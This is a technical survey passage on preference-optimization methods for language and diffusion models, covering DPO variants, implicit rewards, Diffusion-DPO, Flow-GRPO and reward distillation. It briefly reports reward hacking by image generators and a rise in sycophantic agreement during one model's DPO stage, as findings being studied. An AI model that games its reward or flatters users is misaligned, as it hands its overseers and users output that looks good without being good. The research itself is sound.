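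IPO therefore keeps the KL-regularised justification and drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. However, the proof that its loss has a single optimum requires the data to cover every response that the reference policy can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real datasets almost never contain enough constraints for this. The loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far either probability has moved from the reference, so the KL regularisation can fail for IPO too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix where one of three responses never appears in the data and infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

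*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference model's existing preference, so a perfect fit can also leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. On the Pluto prompt with β = 1, "Yes" would remain almost five times as likely as the correct answer.

### KTO: labels without pairs

Preference pairs are scarce and expensive, but many systems can easily collect a thumbs up or down on a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for these ratings. The loss is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

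Let ℓ = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and let z₀ be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. KTO maximises σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) for a desirable response and σ(β(z₀ − ℓ)) for an undesirable one, with an adjustable weight on each kind. Since z₀ is the average of ℓ over the policy's own responses, a desirable response scores well only if training has raised its probability by more than is typical for the policy's output. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating text, so KTO uses a biased estimate that takes little compute, made by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

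KTO keeps the log-ratio as its reward, but Ethayarajh and colleagues derive its loss from a model of human satisfaction, in which β controls how quickly satisfaction levels off, rather than from the KL-regularised objective. Minimising the loss therefore need not give the optimum of that objective.

They present one departure from that optimum as an advantage. When labellers disagree, the optimal DPO policy can favour the response that only a minority preferred. On the Pluto prompt at β = 1, for example, 73% of people choose the correct answer, but "Yes" stays the most likely response. A KTO update with equal weights would instead make the majority's choice more likely relative to the other. The DPO policy still favours "Yes" because the reference favoured it by eight to one and the KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference, not because of a fitting error.

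In the KTO paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. The score was still 50.0 when the model was trained with KTO on only one response from each pair, so the gain did not depend on hidden pairing in the data.

The researchers also tested an even cruder baseline. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every other response −1, then trained on these rewards with an offline version of PPO. This matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. For smaller models, at least, the form of the loss seems to matter more than learning a finely graded reward.

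### SimPO: no reference policy

A model trained with DPO generates text without consulting the reference, although its training reward depended on it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted the training reward to match what the model uses at generation time. They replaced the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ)], where γ is a margin by which the winner should lead.

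Averaging log-probability over tokens changes which responses score higher. If a 10-token answer has a total log-probability of −10 and a 40-token answer has −32, the total favours the short answer, but the averages of −1 and −0.8 favour the long one. Without averaging, training has to raise the probability of a long preferred response further to make up for its length, and Meng and colleagues found that training then produced longer and worse text.

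SimPO has no KL term. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point, and they report that the divergence stays low in practice. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later partly derived SimPO's objective. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, the same algebra that leads to DPO gives a reward proportional to log π(y | x). SimPO's division by length and its margin do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions.

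Çağatan and Akgün also used the entropy objective for online RL with an explicit reward model, training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the entropy-regularised models over-optimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve on its starting point even at much lower rates. They suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin restrain it. They trained each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be noise.

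Leaving out the reference model saves less memory than it might seem to, because a developer using DPO can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory use.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and against an earlier GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

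| | Mistral-7B base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

A sound KL derivation evidently didn't guarantee a good score. IPO fixes a known flaw in DPO but did worse than DPO in all four columns, and SimPO, which has no KL term, did best. However, SimPO has an extra setting to tune, and the ranking may not hold on other data. Lambert thinks the choice among such losses matters far less than the starting model and the data.

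### The objection from explicit preference optimization

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to the way DPO and IPO use the reference model. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Training should improve the poor responses and leave the ideal ones alone. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss can do both if it depends on each pair of responses only through a comparison of their ratios π/π_ref. This result applies to DPO and IPO but not to KTO or SimPO.

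This is because these losses measure success by movement away from the reference. When the policy equals the reference, both responses have the same implicit reward, whichever one the labellers prefer. For almost any set of preferences, moving the policy can then lower the loss, even on prompts where the reference was already right.

Whether DPO learns the right policy depends on what "right" means. Hu and colleagues call a policy optimal if its probabilities match people's preferences, so that a response people choose twice as often as another is also twice as likely. Suppose three responses have ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference policy already has these values. DPO at β = 1 multiplies each reference probability by the matching preference strength, which here means squaring it, and then rescales to get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This moves the policy away from the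 ideal, and a smaller β would concentrate it further on the first response.

Their alternative, EXPO, also trains the policy directly on offline data without a reward model. "Explicit" describes the objective, which states its aims as separate terms. One version is

L_EXPO(π) = E[log(1 + π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x))] + λ E[KL(π_ref(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. The first term is lowest when the policy matches people's preferences, and the second when it matches the reference. If the reference is already ideal, both terms have the same minimum and the policy stays there. Otherwise it settles somewhere between the two. A second version makes the policy's implied choice probabilities approach a weighted average of people's and the reference's.

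The first term of EXPO's loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference, so it still contains an implicit reward, log π(y | x). EXPO changes DPO by moving the reference out of the reward and into a separate penalty.

In a small simulation with three responses, ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and very weak regularisation, EXPO recovered those values, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. EXPO's length-corrected win rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, EXPO scored higher than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and its responses were more varied than DPO's.

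A defender of DPO can reply that the theorem's result comes from the KL-regularised objective, which RLHF also uses. A perfect explicit reward model followed by perfect RL at β = 1 would also raise 0.6 to 0.78. By that objective's standard, this is an improvement because the policy gives the most preferred response more often.

The disagreement is then about how a policy should handle divided preferences. Matching them makes sense for questions of taste, where always giving the majority's favourite would erase variety, but less sense when one answer is correct. A policy that matched the labellers' preferences on the Pluto prompt would reproduce their mistakes and give the correct answer only 58% of the time.

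EXPO's guarantee also assumes that the loss reflects the true preference probabilities. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 0 or 1, so EXPO's loss would also push the policy away from an ideal reference.

### DPO in current training pipelines

DPO took some months to catch on, while developers worked out what data suited it and found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert dates its breakthrough to the chatbot Zephyr in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that later used it or a variant. In his assessment, DPO-style methods perform slightly worse than RL in controlled comparisons, but developers still use them because they are simple and allow quick experiments with data.

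In openly documented pipelines, DPO now usually appears alongside RL. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, that were both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally RL with verifiable rewards, such as a check on whether a mathematical answer is correct. DPO thus handles the preference data, and RL uses rewards that don't have to be learned from preferences. *WildTrace* (2026) used the same three kinds of training in its experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

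*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a less orderly combination of methods. Its developers first trained the model to imitate a stronger one, then ran one epoch of offline DPO. They then alternated RL with short periods of supervised fine-tuning, because long RL runs became unstable. Their version of DPO divides the implicit reward by the response's length, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model. Dividing by length weakens the link to the KL-regularised objective, which penalises the log-ratio of the whole response.

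Preference data have also changed. Around the release of Tülu 3 in 2024, developers thought it important for some responses to come from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, instead used *delta learning*, which is based on the assumption that the contrast between the two responses matters more than their source. Their developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Because the larger model's response is always the chosen one, no person or reward model has to judge the pair.

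Olmo 3's DPO data contained 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says, more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through the RL that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

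## Implicit rewards in diffusion models

The DPO loss requires the probability of a finished output under both the policy and the reference. Researchers can compute these probabilities exactly for language models but not for diffusion models, the dominant method for generating images. For diffusion models, they instead estimate the log-ratio from how well the policy and the reference each remove noise from an image. Training with this estimate can improve an image generator even when the estimate poorly predicts which of two existing images people prefer.

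### How a diffusion model generates an image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. To train one, developers take an image y, draw Gaussian noise ε and mix the two:

y_t = a_t y + s_t ε

The timestep t runs from 0, where the mixture is the clean image, to T, where it is almost pure noise. A neural network receives y_t, t and the prompt x, and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error ‖ε − ε_π(y_t, t, x)‖². To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses its prediction to draw a slightly cleaner version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL work in a compressed representation of the image, called the latent space, and a decoder then produces the pixels. Newer flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, work similarly but predict the difference ε − y.

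In the standard formulation, each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the network's prediction, so the probability of one step is easy to compute. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of one path from noise to image. However, many paths can end at the same image, so the image's probability is an integral over all of them. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that training on the image's probability would mean backpropagating through the whole denoising process, which takes far more memory. Language models avoid the problem because only one sequence of intermediate states leads to a given sequence of tokens.

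### The Diffusion-DPO surrogate

Wallace, Dang and colleagues proposed a way around the integral in 2023, called Diffusion-DPO. They apply the KL-regularised objective to paths instead of images. Let h be a path that ends at image y, and let the reward of y be the average reward of the paths by which the policy reaches it. The KL divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their images, so penalising the first also limits the second. The closed-form optimum now holds for paths, and the implicit reward of an image becomes

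r̂(x, y) = β E[log(π(h | x) / π_ref(h | x))]

where the average is over paths ending at y. Each log-ratio is a sum of T terms, one per denoising step.

The paths by which a model would have reached a given image are hard to sample, so Diffusion-DPO approximates them by adding noise to the image, as in ordinary training. The DPO loss also applies −log σ to an average over steps, so computing it exactly would require every step. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of the single-step losses is an upper bound on this loss. Diffusion-DPO minimises that bound, which needs only one random timestep per update.

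Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the remaining algebra. The policy and the reference each predict a Gaussian step with the same variance, so the expected log-ratio depends only on how far their means, μ_π and μ_ref, lie from the mean μ_q of the correct step back towards the known image:

(‖μ_q − μ_ref‖² − ‖μ_q − μ_π‖²) / (2σ_t²)

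Here σ_t² is the variance of the step. Each predicted mean is a linear function of the predicted noise, so the distances between means turn into errors in predicting noise. Define the policy's reduction in error as

d_t(x, y) = ‖ε − ε_ref(y_t, t, x)‖² − ‖ε − ε_π(y_t, t, x)‖²

The implicit reward is then approximately βT E[ω_t d_t(x, y)], averaged over timesteps and noise, where ω_t is a weight for each timestep. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

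L = −E[log σ(βT ω_t (d_t(x, y_w) − d_t(x, y_l)))]

An image thus has a high implicit reward if fine-tuning has made the model better at removing noise from it.

This surrogate can be higher or lower than the true log-ratio, because a model's denoising loss gives only a lower bound on an image's log-probability, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the log-ratio. Earlier work also departed from the derivation by treating ω_t as a constant instead of a weight that varies with the noise level, as Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*.

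### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and a labeller prefers the image with the legible number. The table gives invented errors at three noise levels.

| | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image, reference error | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.283 |
| Preferred image, policy error | 0.592 | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.279 |
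| Reduction | 0.008 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Rejected image, reference error | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| Rejected image, policy error | 0.503 | 0.181 | 0.039 | 0.241 |
| Reduction | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

If βTω_t is 200 at every level, the implicit rewards are 0.8 and −0.2. The gap of 1 implies that people choose the preferred image 73% of the time. The multiplier has to be large because the differences in error are small. Kang and colleagues used a β of 5,000.

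Ranking the images by the policy's error alone would reverse the order, because the rejected image has the lower average error. Images with plain backgrounds and little detail tend to be easy to denoise whether or not anyone likes them. Subtracting the reference model's error removes this advantage, just as dividing by π_ref removes the bonus for common phrasings in text.

The reward gaps also differ across the three noise levels. They are 2.2, 1.2 and −0.4, so the policy still favours the rejected image at high noise. The corresponding losses are 0.11, 0.26 and 0.91, which average 0.43, whereas the loss computed from the average gap would be only 0.31. Diffusion-DPO minimises the average of the three losses, so it pushes the policy to favour the preferred image at every noise level, not just on average.

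### Preferences at individual steps

That pressure is questionable if the labeller's reason has nothing to do with some of the steps. A model settles an image's layout at high noise and adds details later, so whether a "42" is legible depends mostly on the later steps. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies a preference that stays the same across steps as Diffusion-DPO's core assumption, and describes methods that relax it.

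D3PO takes the steps as its starting point. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The model generates two images from the same initial noise, a person picks one, and D3PO applies the DPO loss separately at each step of the two recorded paths:

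L_t = −E[log σ(β log(π(a_w | s_w) / π_ref(a_w | s_w)) − β log(π(a_l | s_l) / π_ref(a_l | s_l)))]

Here s and a are the state and action at step t on the winning and losing paths. These step probabilities are exact, so D3PO needs no denoising surrogate. But it does need the paths, so the model has to generate the images itself, whereas Diffusion-DPO can learn from any collection of labelled images. Handling one step at a time also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that updating on a whole path at once would take more than 100 gigabytes.

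D3PO still assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Its derivation also equates the log-ratio with the value Q* of an action. As *From r to Q* showed for tokens, the log-ratio is an advantage, which is Q* minus the value of the state before the action. When the two paths are compared, that state value cancels at the first step, because both start from the same noise, but not at later steps, where the noisy images differ.

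*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) instead creates a separate training signal for each timestep. The "score" in the title is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, which a network's noise prediction estimates up to a scale factor. At each timestep, the method, DDSPO, takes a winning and a losing prediction from a contrasting pair of models. One version trains the two models on labelled preferences. Another needs no preference data and runs the pretrained model once with the original prompt and once with a deliberately degraded one.

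*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Diffusion-DPO surrogate but changes how much each part of it counts. It adds the same noise to both images and gives more weight to the regions and timesteps where the reference model's errors on the two differ, especially where these correspond to words in the prompt. In a blind study with SDXL, raters preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. The reference model can therefore help locate a preference as well as cancel the bonus for easy images.

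### How well the implicit reward predicts human choices

Kang and colleagues tested the implicit rewards of several models on 5,000 random pairs from the validation set of Pick-a-Pic v2, a large collection of human choices between generated images. The released Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave the higher reward to the preferred image in 48.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Three other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images alone, scored between 50.7% and 51.3%. Kang and colleagues' own variant of Diffusion-DPO reached 60.1%.

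Explicit scorers do much better on the tests researchers have run. PickScore and HPSv2 were both made by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on human choices. PickScore's training data came from users of a web app who generated and rated their own pairs of images, while HPSv2's came from annotators (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023). *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these and newer scorers on four other sets of human preferences.

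| Reward | Test pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, implicit | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 48.3 |
| Kang and colleagues' variant, implicit | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 60.1 |
| PickScore, explicit | Average of four other sets | 69.5 |
| HPSv2, explicit | Average of four other sets | 70.1 |
| DiNa-LRM, explicit, built on a diffusion model | Average of four other sets | 71.5 |
| HPSv3, explicit, built on a vision-language model | Average of four other sets | 74.8 |

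The implicit and explicit figures come from different pairs, so the gaps between them aren't exact. PickScore's accuracy, for example, ranged from 62.7% to 79.4% across the four sets, and Kang and colleagues did not report its accuracy on their 5,000 pairs. They also defined the reward they tested at a single timestep, and random noise in such a measurement pulls the accuracy towards 50%. Averaging over many timesteps and noise samples might give a higher figure.

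Liu and colleagues' DiNa-LRM suggests that diffusion networks do have the necessary information. It adds a scoring layer to the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and was trained on about 800,000 labelled pairs. Even when the researchers froze the diffusion network and trained only the added layers, accuracy averaged 70.3%. The model was most accurate on images with a moderate amount of noise, and less accurate on almost clean or very noisy ones. An implicit reward that weights all timesteps equally may therefore give too little weight to the useful ones, although these experiments did not compare the two kinds of reward with the same network and data.

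A diffusion model can have a poor implicit reward and still generate better images. The Diffusion-DPO model that scored 48.3% generated images with higher PickScores than the original model's for 77.8% of prompts. Pick-a-Pic contains images from many models and settings, and a policy can improve its own output without learning to rank all those images. The surrogate is also a small difference between two large errors, so a slight change in the network can improve its images while leaving the reward too noisy to rank a single pair.

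Kang and colleagues improved both the images and the reward, mostly by changing the reference. They replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals and froze it once it had moved a set distance from the pretrained model. Without that limit, frequent updates ruined the images. On average across five automatic scorers, the resulting images won 76.8% of comparisons with the original model's, up from 69.4% for their own run of standard Diffusion-DPO. Giving more weight to the noisiest timesteps, where implicit rewards are smallest, raised this to 78.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images also reached 76.8%, so the rejected images gave standard Diffusion-DPO no benefit in this test.

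### Preference alignment as guidance

In most image generators, *classifier-free guidance* strengthens the effect of the prompt. The model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without)

The guidance weight w is usually greater than 1. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) applies this formula to preferences. Its method, preference-guided diffusion, uses the reference model in place of the unprompted model and a policy trained with Diffusion-DPO in place of the prompted one.

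In terms of log-probabilities, the formula gives log π_ref + w(log π − log π_ref), which is log π_ref plus w/β times the implicit reward. A guidance weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing β by 4, but the user can set it when generating images, without further training. This equivalence is approximate, because combining noise predictions at each step doesn't sample exactly from the combined distribution.

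The method lets developers stop fine-tuning early and amplify the small change afterwards. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with points on a plane that form eight clusters, four preferred and four rejected. A model trained for a long time with Diffusion-DPO overfitted and lost some of the preferred clusters, while guidance from a briefly trained model avoided this.

A second version drops the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, using the ordinary denoising loss, and adds the difference between their predictions to the base model's prediction. The implicit reward now compares the two fine-tuned copies directly, without the reference model. Jiang and colleagues report that both versions beat Diffusion-DPO on automatic reward scores, similarity to real images and variety. However, generation takes more computation because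 each step needs predictions from two or three networks.

### Training on an explicit reward

If a developer has a scorer, the most direct way to train the generator with it is to backpropagate through it. The generator produces an image, the scorer rates it, and the gradient of the score shows how to change the generator's weights. This requires a differentiable scorer, so it works with PickScore but not with a program that counts objects. It also uses a lot of memory, since the gradient has to pass through the scorer, the image decoder and at least part of the denoising process.

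Liu and colleagues used this approach to compare DiNa-LRM, which scores images in the latent space, with HPSv3, which needs decoded pixels. DiNa-LRM cut peak memory by 51.4%. Over 150 updates, its score rose together with PickScore, which they had kept out of training as a check. In longer runs, they observed *reward hacking*, in which the generator raises its score without making better images. The images contained unwanted objects and drifted in style.

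RL removes the need for a differentiable scorer. Like D3PO, DDPO (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action, but it rewards the path with an explicit score for the final image. DPOK adds a KL penalty. Flow-GRPO (2025) extends the idea to flow-matching models. It generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely. These methods can use almost any reward, but they must generate images throughout training and record the paths. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives such requirements as one reason to prefer DPO.

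Flow-GRPO shows that training an image generator on an explicit reward can both improve and damage it. GenEval is an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects with the right numbers, colours and positions. Training on it raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Without a KL penalty, the model's rating on ImageReward, a learned scorer not used in training, fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score and its ImageReward rating rose from 0.87 to 1.03.

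### Centered Reward Distillation

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, CRD, keeps an explicit reward but trains the policy so that its implicit reward matches the explicit one. Even at the optimum, the two rewards differ by the per-prompt constant, so fitting one directly to the other would train the policy toward an unknown target.

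In CRD, the constant cancels as it does in DPO, because the method generates K images for the same prompt and subtracts a group average from each kind of reward. The loss with equal weights is

L_CRD = E[(1/K) Σ_i ((r_i − r̄) − (r̂_i − r̂̄))²]

where r_i is the external reward of image i, r̂_i is its implicit reward, and r̄ and r̂̄ are the two group averages. CRD estimates r̂_i with the denoising surrogate, using the flow model's errors in predicting ε − y.

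Suppose three images have external rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and implicit rewards of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Subtracting each set's average (0.5 and −0.1) gives (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). The loss is the mean of the squared differences, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, or about 0.047. Adding 10 to all three external rewards would not change the loss. The gradient raises the first image's implicit reward relative to the group and lowers the third's, until the gaps between the implicit rewards match those between the external rewards.

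CRD gets the size of each reward gap from the external reward, whereas DPO and IPO learn only which response won. When there are two images and the average puts all its weight on the better one, CRD's loss reduces to half the squared difference between the implicit and external reward gaps, a loss that other researchers had already used to distil rewards into language models. Zhu and colleagues found that the weighting made little difference and mostly used equal weights.

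In practice, CRD first standardises the rewards within each group, dividing them by their standard deviation. This discards their scale, so a group of nearly identical images gets the same spread of rewards as a group that ranges from excellent to terrible. This amounts to using a smaller β for the first group.

CRD trains online on images generated by a slowly updated copy of the policy. It doesn't need to store the denoising paths, because it computes the surrogate by adding new noise to the finished images. Zhu and colleagues say this makes it converge much faster than Flow-GRPO.

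#### Measures against reward hacking

Like Kang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues use a moving reference, because the log-ratio becomes noisy when the policy is far from a fixed reference. A moving reference also weakens the KL penalty. If each round reached its optimum and the reference then moved there, K rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(Kr/β), the same as a single round with β divided by K. On the Pluto prompt with β = 1, four rounds would raise the correct answer's probability to 0.86, compared with 0.23 after one. If the reward is imperfect, this concentrates the policy on outputs that the scorer overrates.

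Real training may not follow this idealised account. When Kang and colleagues cut β to a fifth of its value, the average win rate barely changed, while changing the reference raised it by more than seven points. Their runs were evidently far from the optimum the formula describes.

CRD counters the drift in several ways:

- It uses separate models for generating images and for the reference in the log-ratio. The generating model follows the policy closely, while the reference moves more slowly. When the reference moved quickly in a test with a reward for legible text, the outputs collapsed to plain lettering on flat backgrounds.
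- It adds a KL penalty towards the original pretrained model, which never moves. For this anchor, Zhu and colleagues use the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, since its unguided images are much worse and would pull the policy towards low quality.
- It multiplies the strength of that penalty by the image's external reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Poor images can change freely, while images that already score well stay close to the pretrained model.

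#### Results on GenEval and text rendering

Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval and on an optical character recognition (OCR) reward, which checks whether the requested text appears in the image. The last three columns in the table show scores that the methods did not train on, measured on different prompts. DiffusionNFT is another RL method that adds noise to finished images instead of storing paths.

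| Training reward | Method | Training score | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| GenEval | CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
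| OCR | Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| OCR | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| OCR | CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

DiffusionNFT had the highest OCR score but by far the worst images. CRD's text accuracy was five points lower, but its other scores stayed close to the original model's. CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty is speed; it had no clear advantage in quality. The two tied on OCR, and Flow-GRPO did better on GenEval, especially at giving each object the right colour when there were several (0.86 against 0.73).

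CRD's resistance to reward hacking probably comes more from the anchor than from matching rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed reference, DiffusionNFT aims at the same kind of KL-regularised optimum as CRD, even though its loss contains no log-ratio. When they added their adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT, it too produced fewer blank white backgrounds while keeping a high reward.

CRD can only strengthen behaviour that the pretrained model sometimes produces, because it learns entirely from generated images. After GenEval training, for example, the model still struggled to draw convincing blue or green zebras, although the training prompts covered the colours about evenly.

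### Comparing implicit and explicit training

Yang and colleagues' tests of D3PO come closest to a controlled comparison. The tests used three objectives that a computer can measure: a small image file, a large image file and a high score from an aesthetics predictor. DDPO and DPOK used the actual scores, while D3PO used only which of two images scored higher. Across five random seeds, D3PO did nearly as well as the other two methods. Comparisons can therefore be almost as useful as the scores behind them, at least when the model keeps generating new images to compare.

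That experiment leaves out the main difficulty with explicit rewards, because DDPO and DPOK trained on the true objective instead of a reward model fitted to a limited set of human choices. In Yang and colleagues' human evaluation of how well images matched their prompts, raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a method that weights ordinary fine-tuning by a learned reward. That method uses an explicit reward less effectively than RL does, so this result also doesn't establish whether implicit or explicit rewards work better.

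None of these studies combines fitting an explicit reward model to the preference pairs Diffusion-DPO uses, optimising the same generator against it with the same computation, and asking people to judge the images. Comparing Diffusion-DPO's published scores with Flow-GRPO's cannot replace such an experiment, because the base models, training data and prompts all differ. Most of the evaluations also rely on explicit scorers. PickScore was trained on the original version of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that many Diffusion-DPO models train on, so it may favour those models over ones trained for another purpose.

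Diffusion-DPO and training on an explicit reward typically fail in different ways. Kang and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO tended to change the original model's images only slightly. On SDXL, its images scored higher than the original model's 72.6% of the time on PickScore, but only 50.9% of the time on an aesthetics predictor. When training goes further, quality can fall. Wang and colleagues taught a small diffusion model to generate points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then trained it to favour points on one half of the circle. Diffusion-DPO moved points towards the preferred half but also pushed many off the circle, the equivalent of an image that no longer looks natural. Models trained on an explicit reward tend instead to meet the scorer's criteria too literally, as with the lettering on blank backgrounds.

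The choice between implicit and explicit rewards also depends on where the preferences come from. A program can check spelling or count objects in any number of new images, so explicit rewards suit those tasks well. Matching people's taste requires collecting human choices with either approach. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that training without a reward model avoids reward-model errors, but that developers can apply a reward model to new prompts and reuse it in later rounds of fine-tuning.

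## The view that implicit rewards should be extracted and reused

DPO uses the implicit reward to train a policy, and most developers have no further use for the reward once the policy is ready. Some researchers want the reward itself. In their view, a trained model and its reference together make a scoring function that needs no further training and would remain useful even if other methods trained better policies than DPO. The pair can also be two checkpoints from before and after an RL run, since these have a log-ratio too, and nobody wants to repeat a run that may have taken hundreds of hours of computation.

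### A DPO model that labels its own samples

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, and the policy's own responses gradually come to differ from them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, proposed a method called DICE that labels new responses with the implicit reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
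2. The log-ratio between this policy and the previous round's policy gives each response a score.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes y_w and the lowest-scoring becomes y_l.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, with the current policy as the reference.

This can improve the policy even though the policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward and the new labels contain no new human judgments. The policy is optimal only under a KL penalty, and moving the reference forward each round weakens that penalty. The new pairs also apply the learned ranking to the policy's own responses, which Chen and colleagues suspect is one of the main sources of the gain.

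The raw implicit reward strongly favoured long responses. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character, chosen so that winners and losers had nearly the same average length. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs so that the policy would not rely only on its own labels.

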